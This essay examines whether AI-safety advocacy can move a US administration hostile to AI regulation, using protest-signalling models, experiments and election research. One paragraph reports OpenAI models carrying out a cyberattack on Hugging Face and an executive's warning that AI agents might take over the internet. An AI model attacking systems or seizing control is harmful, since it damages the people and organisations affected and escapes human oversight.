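# Whether civil-society advocacy changes policy under governments opposed to AI regulation

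## What the question means and why it is hard to answer

In a poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of US adults said artificial intelligence (AI) is developing too fast, and 67% disapproved of President Donald Trump's handling of it (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to give priority to keeping AI under human control, according to the pollsters' own account (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Trump, whose administration would have to slow or regulate AI, disagrees that it is developing too fast.

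Groups that campaign for AI rules have little staff and money, so time they spend pressing the White House leaves less for state legislatures, court cases and the next election. Political scientists have long asked whether pressuring an unwilling government is worth the effort. Most of their research concerns other causes, so anyone who uses it must judge which findings apply to AI.

### Advocates and their methods

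Civil-society advocacy means attempts by groups outside government and business to change policy. Protest is the most visible method. In 2025, for example, the activist Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Lobbyists meet legislators and officials in private, often bringing draft text. Public campaigns use letters, advertising and the press. Litigation includes lawsuits and amicus briefs, which are arguments that outsiders submit to a court in someone else's case. Election work includes canvassing, endorsements and, in the United States, spending through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

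Advocates for AI safety long preferred to work privately. They took jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks and argued for caution from there, as Transformer reported in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Some have since tried to build a public movement modeled on climate campaigning.

- PauseAI, which has branches in the United States and Britain, asks for a halt to the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could match people at most intellectual work. It holds protests and forbids its members to break the law.
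- ControlAI, founded in London, asks legislators to support binding rules on the most powerful systems and a ban on superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities.
- Encode, which began as a youth organisation, asks state legislatures and Congress for safety and transparency laws covering frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and for protection of children.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobbying group in Washington, asks Congress for federal safeguards and opposes bills that would cancel state laws without putting adequate rules in their place.
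- The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, asks the federal government to leave state AI laws standing, and argues that neither the president nor an agency has the power to override them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces that argument through a year of op-eds and formal comments to agencies.

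PauseAI needs the government to stop an industry that the president champions, whereas EPIC mostly needs it not to act.

Company executives fall outside the definition, even when they ask for something similar. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and his counterparts Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call. Their statements reached the same officials as the campaigners' did, so it is harder to tell which statements had an effect.

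### What the administration opposes

Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. His administration later cancelled the requirement that developers share safety test results with the federal government (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* treats the speech as typical of official thinking at the time. In July Trump launched the AI Action Plan at an event in Washington (Fortune, 2025). The plan aimed to cut red tape, and Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described its approach as hands-off and pro-growth. In December Trump issued an order against state AI laws.

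Trump's rhetoric against AI regulation hardened in September 2026. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrails AI needs are those of a strong and smart president, and called warnings that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. Ten days later, hours before hosting China's president, Xi Jinping, he posted that AI would be a big topic of their talks but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". The Los Angeles Times, in *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026), interpreted this as refusing to negotiate any limits on development. Trump did not soften his position after Democrats won control of Congress in November. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States would not allow regulation to "control and stifle" the technology, as Hürriyet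 Daily News reported in *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

His administration has nonetheless intervened in the industry a good deal. A June 2026 order set up federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, the Magnolia Tribune reported in *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. In late September six companies signed a voluntary 308-word safety pact at the White House, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then said it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over dangers to consumers. *Trump's shadow AI policy* (Axios, 2026) described the result as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The president's advisers also do not all agree. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued for modest voluntary guardrails and, according to the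 Los Angeles Times, has shaped policy in that direction.

So the administration opposes binding rules, but it will test models, question companies and extract promises from them. Trump has already gone part of the way toward voluntary testing, so an advocate's success in getting a voluntary scheme would be weak evidence that advocacy can win a statute.

### Two kinds of hostility

A hostile government is one whose leaders oppose the policy that advocates want, in this case binding rules on AI. "Hostile" covers two separate conditions. Ideological distance is how far a politician's policy preferences are from the advocates'. Electoral exposure is how much the politician stands to lose at the next election by refusing what they want.

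The politics of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, shows how a politician's views can differ from their electoral incentives. Trump kept supporting data centres in 2026 while candidates of both parties distanced themselves from them, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. A Republican in a close race might have agreed with Trump about the economic benefits and still avoided a local project, because voters who objected to it could end the candidate's career. Voters can't remove Trump for his views on AI because the Constitution bars him from a third term, though he can lose allies in Congress, and he did.

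Exposure also depends on salience, the weight voters give an issue when they decide how to vote. A politician can safely ignore a large majority's opinion about AI if those people vote on the price of food. The 64% who think AI is moving too fast are therefore only a loose measure of the electoral threat to politicians.

Distance does not simply follow party either. In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to test and approve the most powerful models before release, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). The signatories agree with Trump on much else, but their demand is stricter than anything he has accepted. According to the headline of Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026), much of Trump's political base favours regulation.

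There are three competing views of advocacy under governments opposed to AI regulation. The first is that these governments do not listen, because politicians discount demands from people whose preferences are far from their own. The second is that movements shift these governments through voters, by changing what the public wants and how much it cares, until refusing becomes politically dangerous. The third is that public pressure provokes backlash, meaning a shift in opinion, votes or policy against the cause, and that quiet work with officials is more effective.

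### Where in the life of a policy advocacy can count

Responsiveness is how far politicians' attention, votes or policies move towards what people demand. Politicians can give an issue attention much more easily than they can pass a law, so it helps to ask which of the three a campaign changed.

- Agenda: advocates get officials to treat something as a problem, as the signatories of the May 2026 letter tried to do with testing before release.
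- Bill: a legislator turns a demand into legal text, as Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar did when they announced legislation to ban superintelligent AI.
- Passage: a legislature enacts the text, as the European Union did in 2024 with an AI Act containing transparency and testing requirements that safety advocates had championed.
- Enforcement: officials apply the rules they have, as the FTC may do through its investigation of AI companies.
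- Blocking: advocates help to stop a measure they dislike, such as preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, which Congress had twice declined to impose on state AI rules by December 2025.

A hostile president's power varies by stage of lawmaking. He cannot stop a senator from introducing a bill, but he can veto it once it passes, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Advocacy groups have an easier task when they want to block a change, because they need to stop it at only one stage, while its supporters must get it through all of them. Success at blocking may therefore be weak evidence that the same groups could get a law of their own past the same president.

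Gains at the later stages can also disappear, so campaigners may have to revise what they counted as victories. Biden's order lasted about fifteen months. The federal centre that tests AI models still exists, but it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

### Why correlation misleads

Suppose people protest against data centres in forty congressional districts, and the representatives of thirty of them then turn against data centres. The protests may have changed the representatives' positions, but local opinion could also explain both the protests and the change. People organise protests where their neighbours are already angry, and representatives who read polls or hear from constituents would have noticed that anger anyway. The protests would then look effective even if they had done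 nothing. Conversely, if campaigners put most of their effort into the hardest cases, effort will be correlated with failure, and advocacy that helps will look ineffective.

The June 2026 order shows why the effect of advocacy is hard to establish. Trump signed the order, under which the government would test advanced models, fifteen days after his allies published their letter on 18 May. The letter may have prompted the order, but so may advances in the technology itself. On 5 May, Axios had reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) that the White House was already drafting a testing framework, and that the administration had recognised how quickly the models' capabilities were growing. Platformer also connected the officials' second thoughts to a new frontier model. Campaigners for older causes seldom had to reckon with this rival explanation in this form, because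 an AI model can become markedly more dangerous within months and alarm officials whom no campaigner has reached.

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump was due to sign a nearly identical order on 21 May but pulled out after a night of pressure from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something that "doomers" wanted, a mocking name for people who fear an AI catastrophe. The episode can be cited in support of three views of advocacy, and the dates alone cannot settle which is right. People who think distant governments do not listen can point to the ban on mandatory licensing in the final text. Those who believe in pressure from voters can point to the letter from Trump's own base and the revival of the order soon afterwards. Those who believe in quiet work can point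 to Sacks's remark, which used the draft's association with campaigners as an argument against it.

Researchers have two main ways round the problem. A natural experiment is a study that uses a chance event to separate cause from correlation. Rain is the usual example. It keeps some people at home on the day of a protest, and it has nothing to do with how angry a town was beforehand. Some towns are wetter than others all year round, so researchers compare places that had the same chance of rain, some of which happened to stay dry. The effect of one extra protester is then

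$$\frac{\text{average outcome in dry towns} - \text{average outcome in wet towns}}{\text{average turnout in dry towns} - \text{average turnout in wet towns}}$$

In an invented example, dry towns average 300 protesters and wet towns 100, and the protesters' preferred candidate later does two percentage points better in the dry towns. The estimated effect is then one point for every hundred extra protesters. The method works only if rain that day affected the later vote solely through the protest, and if protests are large enough for the weather to matter. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI's American branch, has said that its protests are often very small, so researchers are unlikely to be able to run this kind of study on AI protests soon.

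In a survey experiment, researchers divide respondents at random and change one thing between the groups. The respondents can be voters or serving politicians. For example, half of a group of politicians might read that a thousand of their constituents have signed a petition for AI rules, while the other half read nothing about it. Random division makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a clear difference in their answers comes from reading about the petition. Some researchers use the same design outside surveys, sending legislators different information at random and recording how they vote.

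Respondents risk nothing by answering a survey, and an effect that appears within minutes may be gone by the time of a vote. In the United States, researchers also cannot divide presidents into experimental groups. Experiments can show how legislators in general treat demands from people they disagree with, but applying the result to Trump means asking how closely he resembles those legislators in distance and exposure. He is a poor match on exposure, because most of them can run for re-election and he cannot.

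## The view that distant governments do not listen

Politicians may ignore a demand because they dislike the people making it, or because other people's money and votes matter more to them. Economists have a stronger argument that distant governments do not listen, one that assumes the politician acts in good faith. Suppose a policymaker wants whichever policy the facts support and would change course on good evidence. If the protesters' preferences differ enough from hers, she may still be right to learn nothing from their protest, even if a million people turn up.

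### Protest as evidence

In this line of research, protests matter because they reveal things that citizens know and policymakers do not. For example, a teacher may have watched pupils use a chatbot, or an engineer may have seen a model fail a safety test. Turnout combines these observations, but people also protest for reasons unrelated to anything they have observed.

Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, modeled how a rational leader should interpret protest turnout. Protesting takes time and one more person rarely changes the outcome, so people are tempted to leave it to others. Lohmann showed that self-interested people may still take part, but that only some of them reveal information by doing so. Some extremists protest regardless of what they have privately learned, to push the leader toward the policy they prefer, while others stay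 home and hope for an uninformed decision. Moderates who are nearly indifferent between the policies also stay home. Only the activist moderates base their choice on what they know. The leader therefore subtracts the estimated number of extremists from the turnout, and shifts policy if the estimated number of activist moderates passes a threshold.

If 500 people march and officials had expected 450 regulars, only about 50 people's attendance is informative. Officials can predict that PauseAI's members will attend a protest for a halt to AI development, so on Lohmann's reasoning they should give that attendance little weight. The letter that Trump's allies sent him in May 2026 is better evidence, at least from signatories who had not already made up their minds about the industry.

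Lohmann (1995), in *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures*, extended the idea to issues with protesters on both sides, where a policymaker learns from the people who abstain as well as from those who act. If 64% of Americans tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and a few dozen of them attend a protest, a leader may reasonably conclude that most of the 64% are not very worried. The content of a protest also matters. *Loud and Clear* (2017), a study of protest and the US Congress, argues that focused messages are more likely to affect policy than unfocused ones.

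Politicians also discount crowds more crudely, by denying that the protesters know or believe anything. *Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2024) gives the example of Trump's claim that the protesters against Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court nomination were paid. If that were true, the size of the crowd would not be evidence about the nominee.

### Why a larger crowd may not help

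In Lohmann's model, the leader can still learn from a large enough turnout of the right people. In *Public Protests and Policy Making*, Battaglini (2017) found conditions under which no turnout is large enough. Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020) then rebuilt the model with a fixed number of citizens in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* so that they could test it on people.

In the model, put in terms of AI, a policymaker must either keep the status quo or adopt binding rules. Rules are the right policy if advanced AI is dangerous and the wrong one if it is safe, and the two are equally likely at the outset. Each of *n* citizens privately receives a signal, which is evidence that AI is either dangerous or safe and is correct with probability *r*, greater than one half. Each citizen then protests or stays home, and protesting involves no expense, effort or risk. The policymaker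 counts the protesters and then decides.

Everyone in the model agrees about which policy suits which state of the world. They disagree about which mistake is worse. The policymaker's willingness to change policy is

$$V = \frac{\text{her gain from rules if AI is dangerous}}{\text{her loss from rules if AI is safe}}$$

and *v* is the same ratio for the citizens. *V* is below 1, so without further evidence she keeps the status quo. She changes policy once the odds that AI is dangerous reach 1/*V* to one. At *V* = 0.5, for example, she needs odds of two to one, a probability of 67%. Citizens with *v* = 1.5 want rules as soon as the probability reaches 40%. The gap between *V* and *v* is the ideological distance between them.

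The policymaker also cannot commit in advance to changing policy at a given turnout, and the result depends on this. If she could, a protest would work like an election, and a large crowd pooling its signals would almost always get the right answer. Because she can't, she changes policy only if the turnout she sees convinces her.

Now suppose that a protest does inform the policymaker, so that she gives way once turnout reaches some threshold. A citizen whose own signal was reassuring must be willing to stay home, because if people with reassuring signals protest too, everybody protests and she learns nothing from the turnout. His choice matters only if the crowd is exactly one person short of the threshold, in which case he is *pivotal*. A rational citizen therefore considers what he would want in that case.

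He reasons that if he joins, the policymaker will see enough protesters to put the odds of danger at 1/*V* or higher. He knows two things that she does not. One of those protesters is himself, and he has no alarming signal, so he removes one signal's worth of evidence at most. He also holds a reassuring signal, so he removes another. Each signal multiplies or divides the odds by *r*/(1 − *r*), which leaves him with odds of at least

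$$\frac{1}{V}\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)^2$$

He wants rules whenever the odds exceed 1/*v*. If the remaining odds are higher than that, he protests in spite of his own evidence, and so does everybody else like him. Hence no informative protest exists if

$$V < v\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)^2$$

The condition does not depend on the number of citizens. When there are more of them, the policymaker requires a larger turnout to be convinced, so a citizen who supposes that his attendance will be decisive faces the same choice as before. A turnout large enough to convince a sceptical policymaker would more than convince him, so he disregards his own information and marches. Because the policymaker understands that citizens march regardless of what they know, she ignores the march.

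With *v* = 1.5 and *r* = 0.6, the bar is 1.5 × 0.667², or 0.67, so a policymaker at *V* = 0.5 learns nothing. At her threshold, the odds are two to one. A signal that is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by 1.5, so removing two such signals leaves the citizen with odds of 0.89 to one, a probability of 47%. He wants rules at any probability of 40% or more, so he protests. With *r* = 0.8, each signal multiplies the odds by four, and the same steps leave him at 11%. He is then content to stay home, and the bar falls to 0.09.

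Clearing this bar is necessary for an informative protest but does not guarantee that one exists. The threshold has to be a whole number of protesters, for one thing, so the evidence at that point may be well above what the policymaker strictly needs. Battaglini and colleagues prove that an informative protest does exist if

$$V \ge \left[v\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)\right]^{\frac{1}{1-1/n}}$$

For a large crowd, the exponent is close to one, so the right-hand side is roughly *v*(1/*r* − 1). Between the two thresholds, the conditions do not settle the question.

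| Precision of signals (*r*), with *v* = 1.5 | No informative protest if *V* is below | Informative protest exists if *V* is at least (large crowd) | Policymaker at *V* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.00 | learns nothing |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.64 | undetermined |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.38 | can learn |

Above the higher threshold, the chance of a wrong decision falls towards zero as the crowd grows. Even then, the model shows only that the policymaker can learn from protests, because there is always another equilibrium in which the policymaker ignores them and citizens, knowing this, protest without regard to their evidence.

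The protesters' zeal is as much an obstacle to informing the policymaker as her reluctance is, because it raises the bar she must reach. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe would want binding rules even if they thought it unlikely. Someone who wants them at a probability of 5% has a *v* of 19. With signals that are right 80% of the time, the bar is then 1.19, which no policymaker who starts out opposed can reach. To have any chance of informing a policymaker with *V* = 0.5, such people would need private evidence that is right more than 86% of the time.

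Turnout can be more informative if citizens talk to one another. When they share their signals in groups of *G* people, each group acts like one better-informed citizen, and in the large-crowd case the higher bar becomes *v*(1/*r* − 1)^*G*. In the example with *r* = 0.6, groups of three lower it to 0.44, so the policymaker at 0.5 can now learn from turnout. Three people who have all received reassuring signals have enough evidence together to stay home even when the rest of the crowd seems alarmed, so the policymaker would learn something if they turned out. However, the policymaker hears fewer independent voices, since each group moves together. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024) gives a related result, that turnout can be informative when citizens have similar information, in cases where it would not be if their signals were independent.

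### How people behaved in the experiments

Battaglini and colleagues tested these predictions on students in a laboratory at New York University and on workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They report totals of 177 students and 721 workers, but the sessions in their list of treatments add up to 163 and 619.

The computer chose between a silver jar, with 60 silver balls and 40 gold ones, and a gold jar with the proportions reversed. Each "citizen" saw the colour of one ball, which made *r* 0.6, and could then send the message "Do not choose the Silver Jar". The "policymakers" saw only the number of messages and picked a jar. In the high-conflict version, a policymaker earned $8 for correctly choosing silver and $1 for correctly choosing gold, while citizens earned $1 and $18. That put *V* at 0.3 and *v* at 6.67, far from meeting the condition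 for an informative protest. In the low-conflict version, *V* was 0.91 and *v* was 1.2, which met the condition. Most games had five citizens, and some on Mechanical Turk had fifty.

Messages in the high-conflict games were strongly related to the balls citizens saw, though in theory they should have been unrelated. In the games with five citizens, 83% to 89% sent the message after seeing gold and 35% to 40% after seeing silver. Conflict did make the messages noisier, since only 12% to 15% sent one after seeing silver under low conflict.

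Policymakers responded less to messages when conflict was high. In the laboratory, a third message out of a possible five raised the chance of choosing gold by 46 percentage points under low conflict and by 7 points under high conflict, and the latter effect was too small to distinguish from zero. On Mechanical Turk, the increases were 54 points under low conflict and 34 under high conflict. Policymakers facing fifty citizens also responded about half as strongly to an extra message near the middle of the range when conflict was high.

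Battaglini and colleagues also measured how often policymakers made the choice they would have made had they seen every ball. On Mechanical Turk, policymakers made that choice significantly less often under high conflict. The laboratory difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Policymakers facing fifty citizens did not do significantly better than those facing five, which fits the claim that having more citizens does not by itself solve the problem.

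In a further version, which used the high-conflict payoffs, citizens saw the balls of everyone in their group of five. They now followed the group. When the number of gold balls in it rose from two to three, a citizen became 33 percentage points more likely to send the message in the laboratory and 31 points more likely on Mechanical Turk. Some of this is built into the design, since citizens in the original game could not see what the majority held. Whether policymakers benefited is a better test, and the evidence on that is more mixed. In the laboratory, they responded more strongly to a third message than they did without sharing (34 points against 14 in this comparison), but their choices did not improve significantly. On Mechanical Turk, their choices improved, although they responded to messages much as they did without sharing. With these payoffs, the theory guarantees an informative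 protest only for groups of about eight, so groups of five were a demanding test.

Overall, the experiments support the direction of the theory but not its strictest conclusion. Distance made protest less informative but not worthless, apparently because many people report what they have seen even when they could gain by exaggerating. Earlier experiments with costless messages found the same habit. However, the subjects were choosing jars for a few dollars, with no party loyalty involved and no way for a group member to share a false signal. Experiments on serving politicians, covered in a later section, are more directly relevant to governments.

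### When protesting costs something

The impossibility result fits petitions best, because signing one takes almost no effort. Ekmekci and Lauermann made taking part burdensome in the model and found that this can make a protest more credible. Someone with alarming evidence will put up with more trouble to be heard than someone with reassuring evidence. If taking part means losing a day's pay, some people will go only if they are alarmed, so the policymaker can learn something from their presence. Protest can be informative in this way even where protest without the burden would be uninformative at any size.

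Battaglini and colleagues had doubted that costs make much difference. In a large crowd, any one person is very unlikely to tip the decision, so people who face a real cost stay home and people who enjoy marching go, whatever their evidence. Ekmekci and Lauermann respond mainly by assuming that protesters care about everyone the policy affects. As the population grows, the chance of tipping the decision shrinks, but the number of people who would benefit grows to match. They report that the same logic holds without this altruism, but that a protest can then withstand less turnout unrelated to evidence.

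In their version, campaigners have some reason for hope but face a different obstacle. Once protest is costly, its influence depends on the policymaker's *burden of proof*, which is how far her beliefs would have to move before she changed policy. Two policymakers might each need to put the probability that AI is dangerous at 67%. An informative protest could persuade one who now puts it at 50%, but might not persuade one who puts it at 2%. More noise reduces how far a protest can move beliefs, and near the limit a small increase in noise can end communication altogether.

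Very eager protesters lose credibility here too, because the more they care, the less any given hardship deters them. A hunger strike like Trazzi's is certainly a hardship, but an official can learn about AI from it only to the extent that the striker would have stayed home if the evidence had looked reassuring.

Battaglini and Bénabou (2003), in *Trust, Coordination, and the Industrial Organization of Political Activism*, reached a conclusion that seems to reverse the first view. They studied a few organised groups, such as unions, which pay to lobby and are tempted to do so even when their own information does not justify it. When the groups are ideologically close to the policymaker, each lobbies too freely, counting on the others to back it up, so she responds only to pressure from nearly all of them. When they are distant, one group's silence counts against another's claim. Each must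 then be more careful not to lobby without justification, so the policymaker can respond to pressure from fewer of them.

This finding does not transfer easily to a hostile government, because even the most distant policymaker in the model would change her mind if she saw a single favourable signal herself. She is closer to a wary moderate than to a president who calls the danger a hoax. The finding does suggest that the AI groups described earlier lose something by always lobbying together. If EPIC or Americans for Responsible Innovation sometimes declined to support a safety bill, policymakers would learn more from their support for the next one.

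### Whether the dispute is about facts

All these models assume that the policymaker and the protesters would want the same policy if they knew the facts, or at least that the policymaker would want what the protesters want when action is warranted. That is optimistic for a hostile government. A president who would refuse binding rules even if he knew that AI was dangerous has a *V* of zero or less, so no evidence, however precise, could persuade him to adopt them.

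Trump's remarks suggest that he disagrees about both the facts and the stakes. In September 2026 he disputed the facts, telling reporters that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". In the same remarks he allowed that guardrails were possible, but then raised the stakes of the contest with China, saying that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). If he thinks losing to China would be ten times worse than leaving a dangerous technology unregulated, his *V* is 0.1, and he needs to be 91% sure of the danger before he acts.

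By November the president was conceding more of the facts without changing his policy. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports that he told Asia-Pacific leaders AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Public statements are poor evidence of what a president believes, and he might keep calling a danger a hoax after changing his mind in private. Still, if he had mainly doubted that the risks exist, we would expect his policy to shift at least a little as he came to admit them.

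The June 2026 order on model testing is the best evidence that facts can change this administration's policy. In April, Anthropic gave a limited number of organisations access to Mythos, a model notably good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. OpenAI then announced GPT-5.5-Cyber. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a legal analysis, credits the two models with reshaping the administration's approach. The Treasury consulted banks on the order, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026).

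Officials already cared about protecting banks and hospitals from hackers, so on this question they and the safety campaigners shared a goal and lacked only the facts. The order directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, as Lennett describes, but does not address wider fears about loss of control. Disagreement about the stakes still weakened the order. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days of access to a model rather than 30, and the Mondaq analysis calls the reduction a compromise between the national security and anti-regulation factions.

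### Expert warnings and incidents

Because the precision of signals matters so much in the model, advocates might do better to put forward fewer, better-informed people. An engineer who has tested a frontier model presumably knows more about its dangers than a passer-by who signs a petition. Ordinary citizens know precisely about other things, such as how a data centre has affected their electricity bill or what a chatbot has said to their child, and on those subjects a large number of them is better evidence.

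Incidents are a different kind of evidence because officials can examine an attack or a test result themselves. They do not have to ask whether the person reporting it would have reported it anyway, so the pivotal reasoning that undermines protests as evidence does not apply. Mythos is an example, and officials responded to it.

The events of September 2026 are less encouraging. In July, OpenAI models had carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei cited the attack in his call for slower development, which Altman and Musk backed, and warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Trump responded with the "hoax" post, even though the executives were well informed and could point to a recent incident. Officials could check that the attack had happened, but they had to take the forecast of a takeover on trust.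 The three executives were also reacting to the same incident, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than three independent warnings would have been.

The administration attacked their motives as well. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported that Vance accepted there were "obviously risks to AI" but said that companies begging for regulation felt to him like a "Trojan horse". Trump made almost the opposite complaint, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. The companies' warnings should count for less if Vance is right that they want rules for some hidden advantage, but if Trump is right that the rules would ruin them, the warnings could lose them money and so deserve extra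 weight on Ekmekci and Lauermann's reasoning. Civil-society groups with no AI products to sell are less open to Vance's objection, but they usually know less about the models than the companies do.

### What the models leave out

One assumption in this body of theory is unfavorable to protest. The policymaker in Battaglini's model never faces an election, so she loses nothing by ignoring a crowd. Lohmann dropped that assumption in *Information Aggregation Through Costly Political Action*, where the incumbent is committed to the status quo and a challenger promises to change it. Protesters in her model address voters, who judge from the size of the protest whether a change would be worthwhile and vote accordingly. Like a policymaker, voters have to decide how far to trust the crowd, but many of them are much closer to the protesters in their preferences than the incumbent is, and so have less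 reason to discount what they see.

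## The view that movements win through voters

Members of a government that stands to lose seats by refusing campaigners may give in to keep their jobs, whatever they think of the demand. If they still refuse, voters can replace them with people who agree with the campaigners. On this view, success depends mostly on how closely voters agree with campaigners, and polls suggest the two hold similar views on AI.

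Trump cannot run again, so campaigners who want to use elections against his AI policy must target other politicians. They can threaten to unseat Republicans in Congress who are seeking re-election, or help elect members who favour binding rules. Neither tactic would remove Trump's veto, which he keeps until January 2029.

### Political mediation

According to the sociologist Edwin Amenta's theory of political mediation, whether this kind of pressure succeeds depends on the political setting and on whether the movement's tactics fit it. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) set out the theory and review the research in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*. They argue that a movement needs many committed people and plausible claims, but that these usually bring results only when officials see some benefit to themselves. For example, a party might gain a new bloc of voters, or an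 agency might gain public support for its work.

How hard campaigners have to push depends on who holds power. If the governing party and the relevant civil servants are sympathetic, a small or symbolic protest may be enough. If they are not, campaigners need what Amenta and colleagues call more assertive action, which threatens something politicians value, usually their positions. Amenta and colleagues rank endorsing a rival as more assertive than a sit-in, although most people would call the sit-in more aggressive, because in their view politicians fear losing an election far more. The theory therefore favours election work over marches for AI campaigners facing a hostile government.

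The theory also gives them little reason to expect a quick and sweeping victory. In the United States, Amenta and colleagues argue, a national movement with far-reaching goals is likely to need all of the following at once:

- a favourable balance of power between the parties
- an issue that is already on the political agenda
- a large and well-organised membership
- credible arguments for both elites and the public
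- a believable threat to reward friends and punish opponents, for instance at elections.

Under a hostile government, the favourable balance of power is missing by definition. Election work may help create it, but on this account binding AI rules would probably have to wait until it exists. Smaller gains, such as getting an issue onto the agenda or adding to an existing policy, seem to require fewer conditions. Amenta and colleagues also list kinds of policy that movements find especially hard to change, including military matters and policies with a lot of money at stake, and frontier AI involves both.

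Amenta developed much of the theory from the American pension movement of the 1930s. Its largest organisation, the Townsend Plan, demanded that the government pay $200 a month to everyone over sixty, and it enrolled two million older Americans in local clubs. Amenta and two colleagues tested the theory on this movement in *Age for Leisure?* (2005), using state-level data from the 1930s and 1940s on Old Age Assistance, then the main public support for the elderly, and a 1939 Senate vote on generous pensions. Legislators whom the movement had endorsed raised spending on old-age programmes, and senators' votes on the pension bill depended partly on the movement's electoral activity. In an earlier study, Amenta found that candidates endorsed by the Plan were more likely to win where it had mobilised more people.

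The Townsend movement never won its $200 pensions, but Amenta, in *When Movements Matter*, credits it with the political impetus behind old-age policy in its formative years. The organisation gained almost a million members very quickly in 1934, yet could not present coherent testimony to Congress. The $200 figure helped to recruit members, but opponents used it to reduce public support for the movement's actual bills, which offered much less. AI groups could face the same difficulty if a call to halt all development attracts volunteers but makes a modest testing bill easier to attack.

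The pension case has two weaknesses as evidence about hostile governments. First, Amenta and his colleagues adjusted for public opinion and other influences, but states where support for pensions was already growing may have both elected the movement's candidates and spent more. Second, the Roosevelt administration wanted some form of old-age provision, so the movement was mostly arguing with it about how generous to be, whereas Trump opposes binding AI rules altogether.

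Research on other movements supports the idea that context matters. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles published in leading sociology journals between 2001 and 2009, which covered 54 cases of movements trying to influence the state. Researchers found some positive effect in 50 cases, and in 47 of those the size of the effect depended on other circumstances, most often which party held power. However, the sample leans towards large and famous movements. Researchers found weak or no influence in only 3 of 24 analyses of the labour, Black civil rights and feminist movements, but weak, absent or negative influence in 13 of 30 analyses of other movements. AI safety groups are much closer in size to these other movements.

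Only one of the 45 articles covered a movement's effect on election results. It concerned the Ku Klux Klan, whose us-against-them message attracted members but hurt the organisation at the polls. Amenta and colleagues concede that scholars have often claimed, but rarely shown, that electoral action is influential. The better evidence on elections comes mainly from economists who use differences in weather to estimate the effect of protests on votes.

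### How researchers use rain

On 15 April 2009, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies of the Tea Party, a new conservative movement. They were protesting against the Democratic-controlled federal government, which was spending heavily to fight the financial crisis. Organisers had chosen the date because American tax returns are due that day, so they could not move the rallies to avoid bad weather. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used that day's rain to estimate the rallies' effects.

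1. They counted a county as rainy if at least a tenth of an inch of rain fell there on the day. Of the 2,758 counties in the study, 588 were rainy.
2. They used April weather from 1980 to 2008 to work out how likely rain was in each county, and compared counties with similar odds. They also adjusted for region, income, race, unemployment and past election results.
3. They checked that rain kept people at home. On average 0.16% of a county's population protested, and rain reduced that by 0.082 percentage points, or about half.
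4. They compared later events in dry and rainy counties. In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 percentage points higher in the dry ones.
5. They divided the difference in votes by the difference in turnout at the rallies. With these rounded figures, 1.04 ÷ 0.082 gives about 12.7 extra Republican votes for each extra protester. The published estimate is 12.59.

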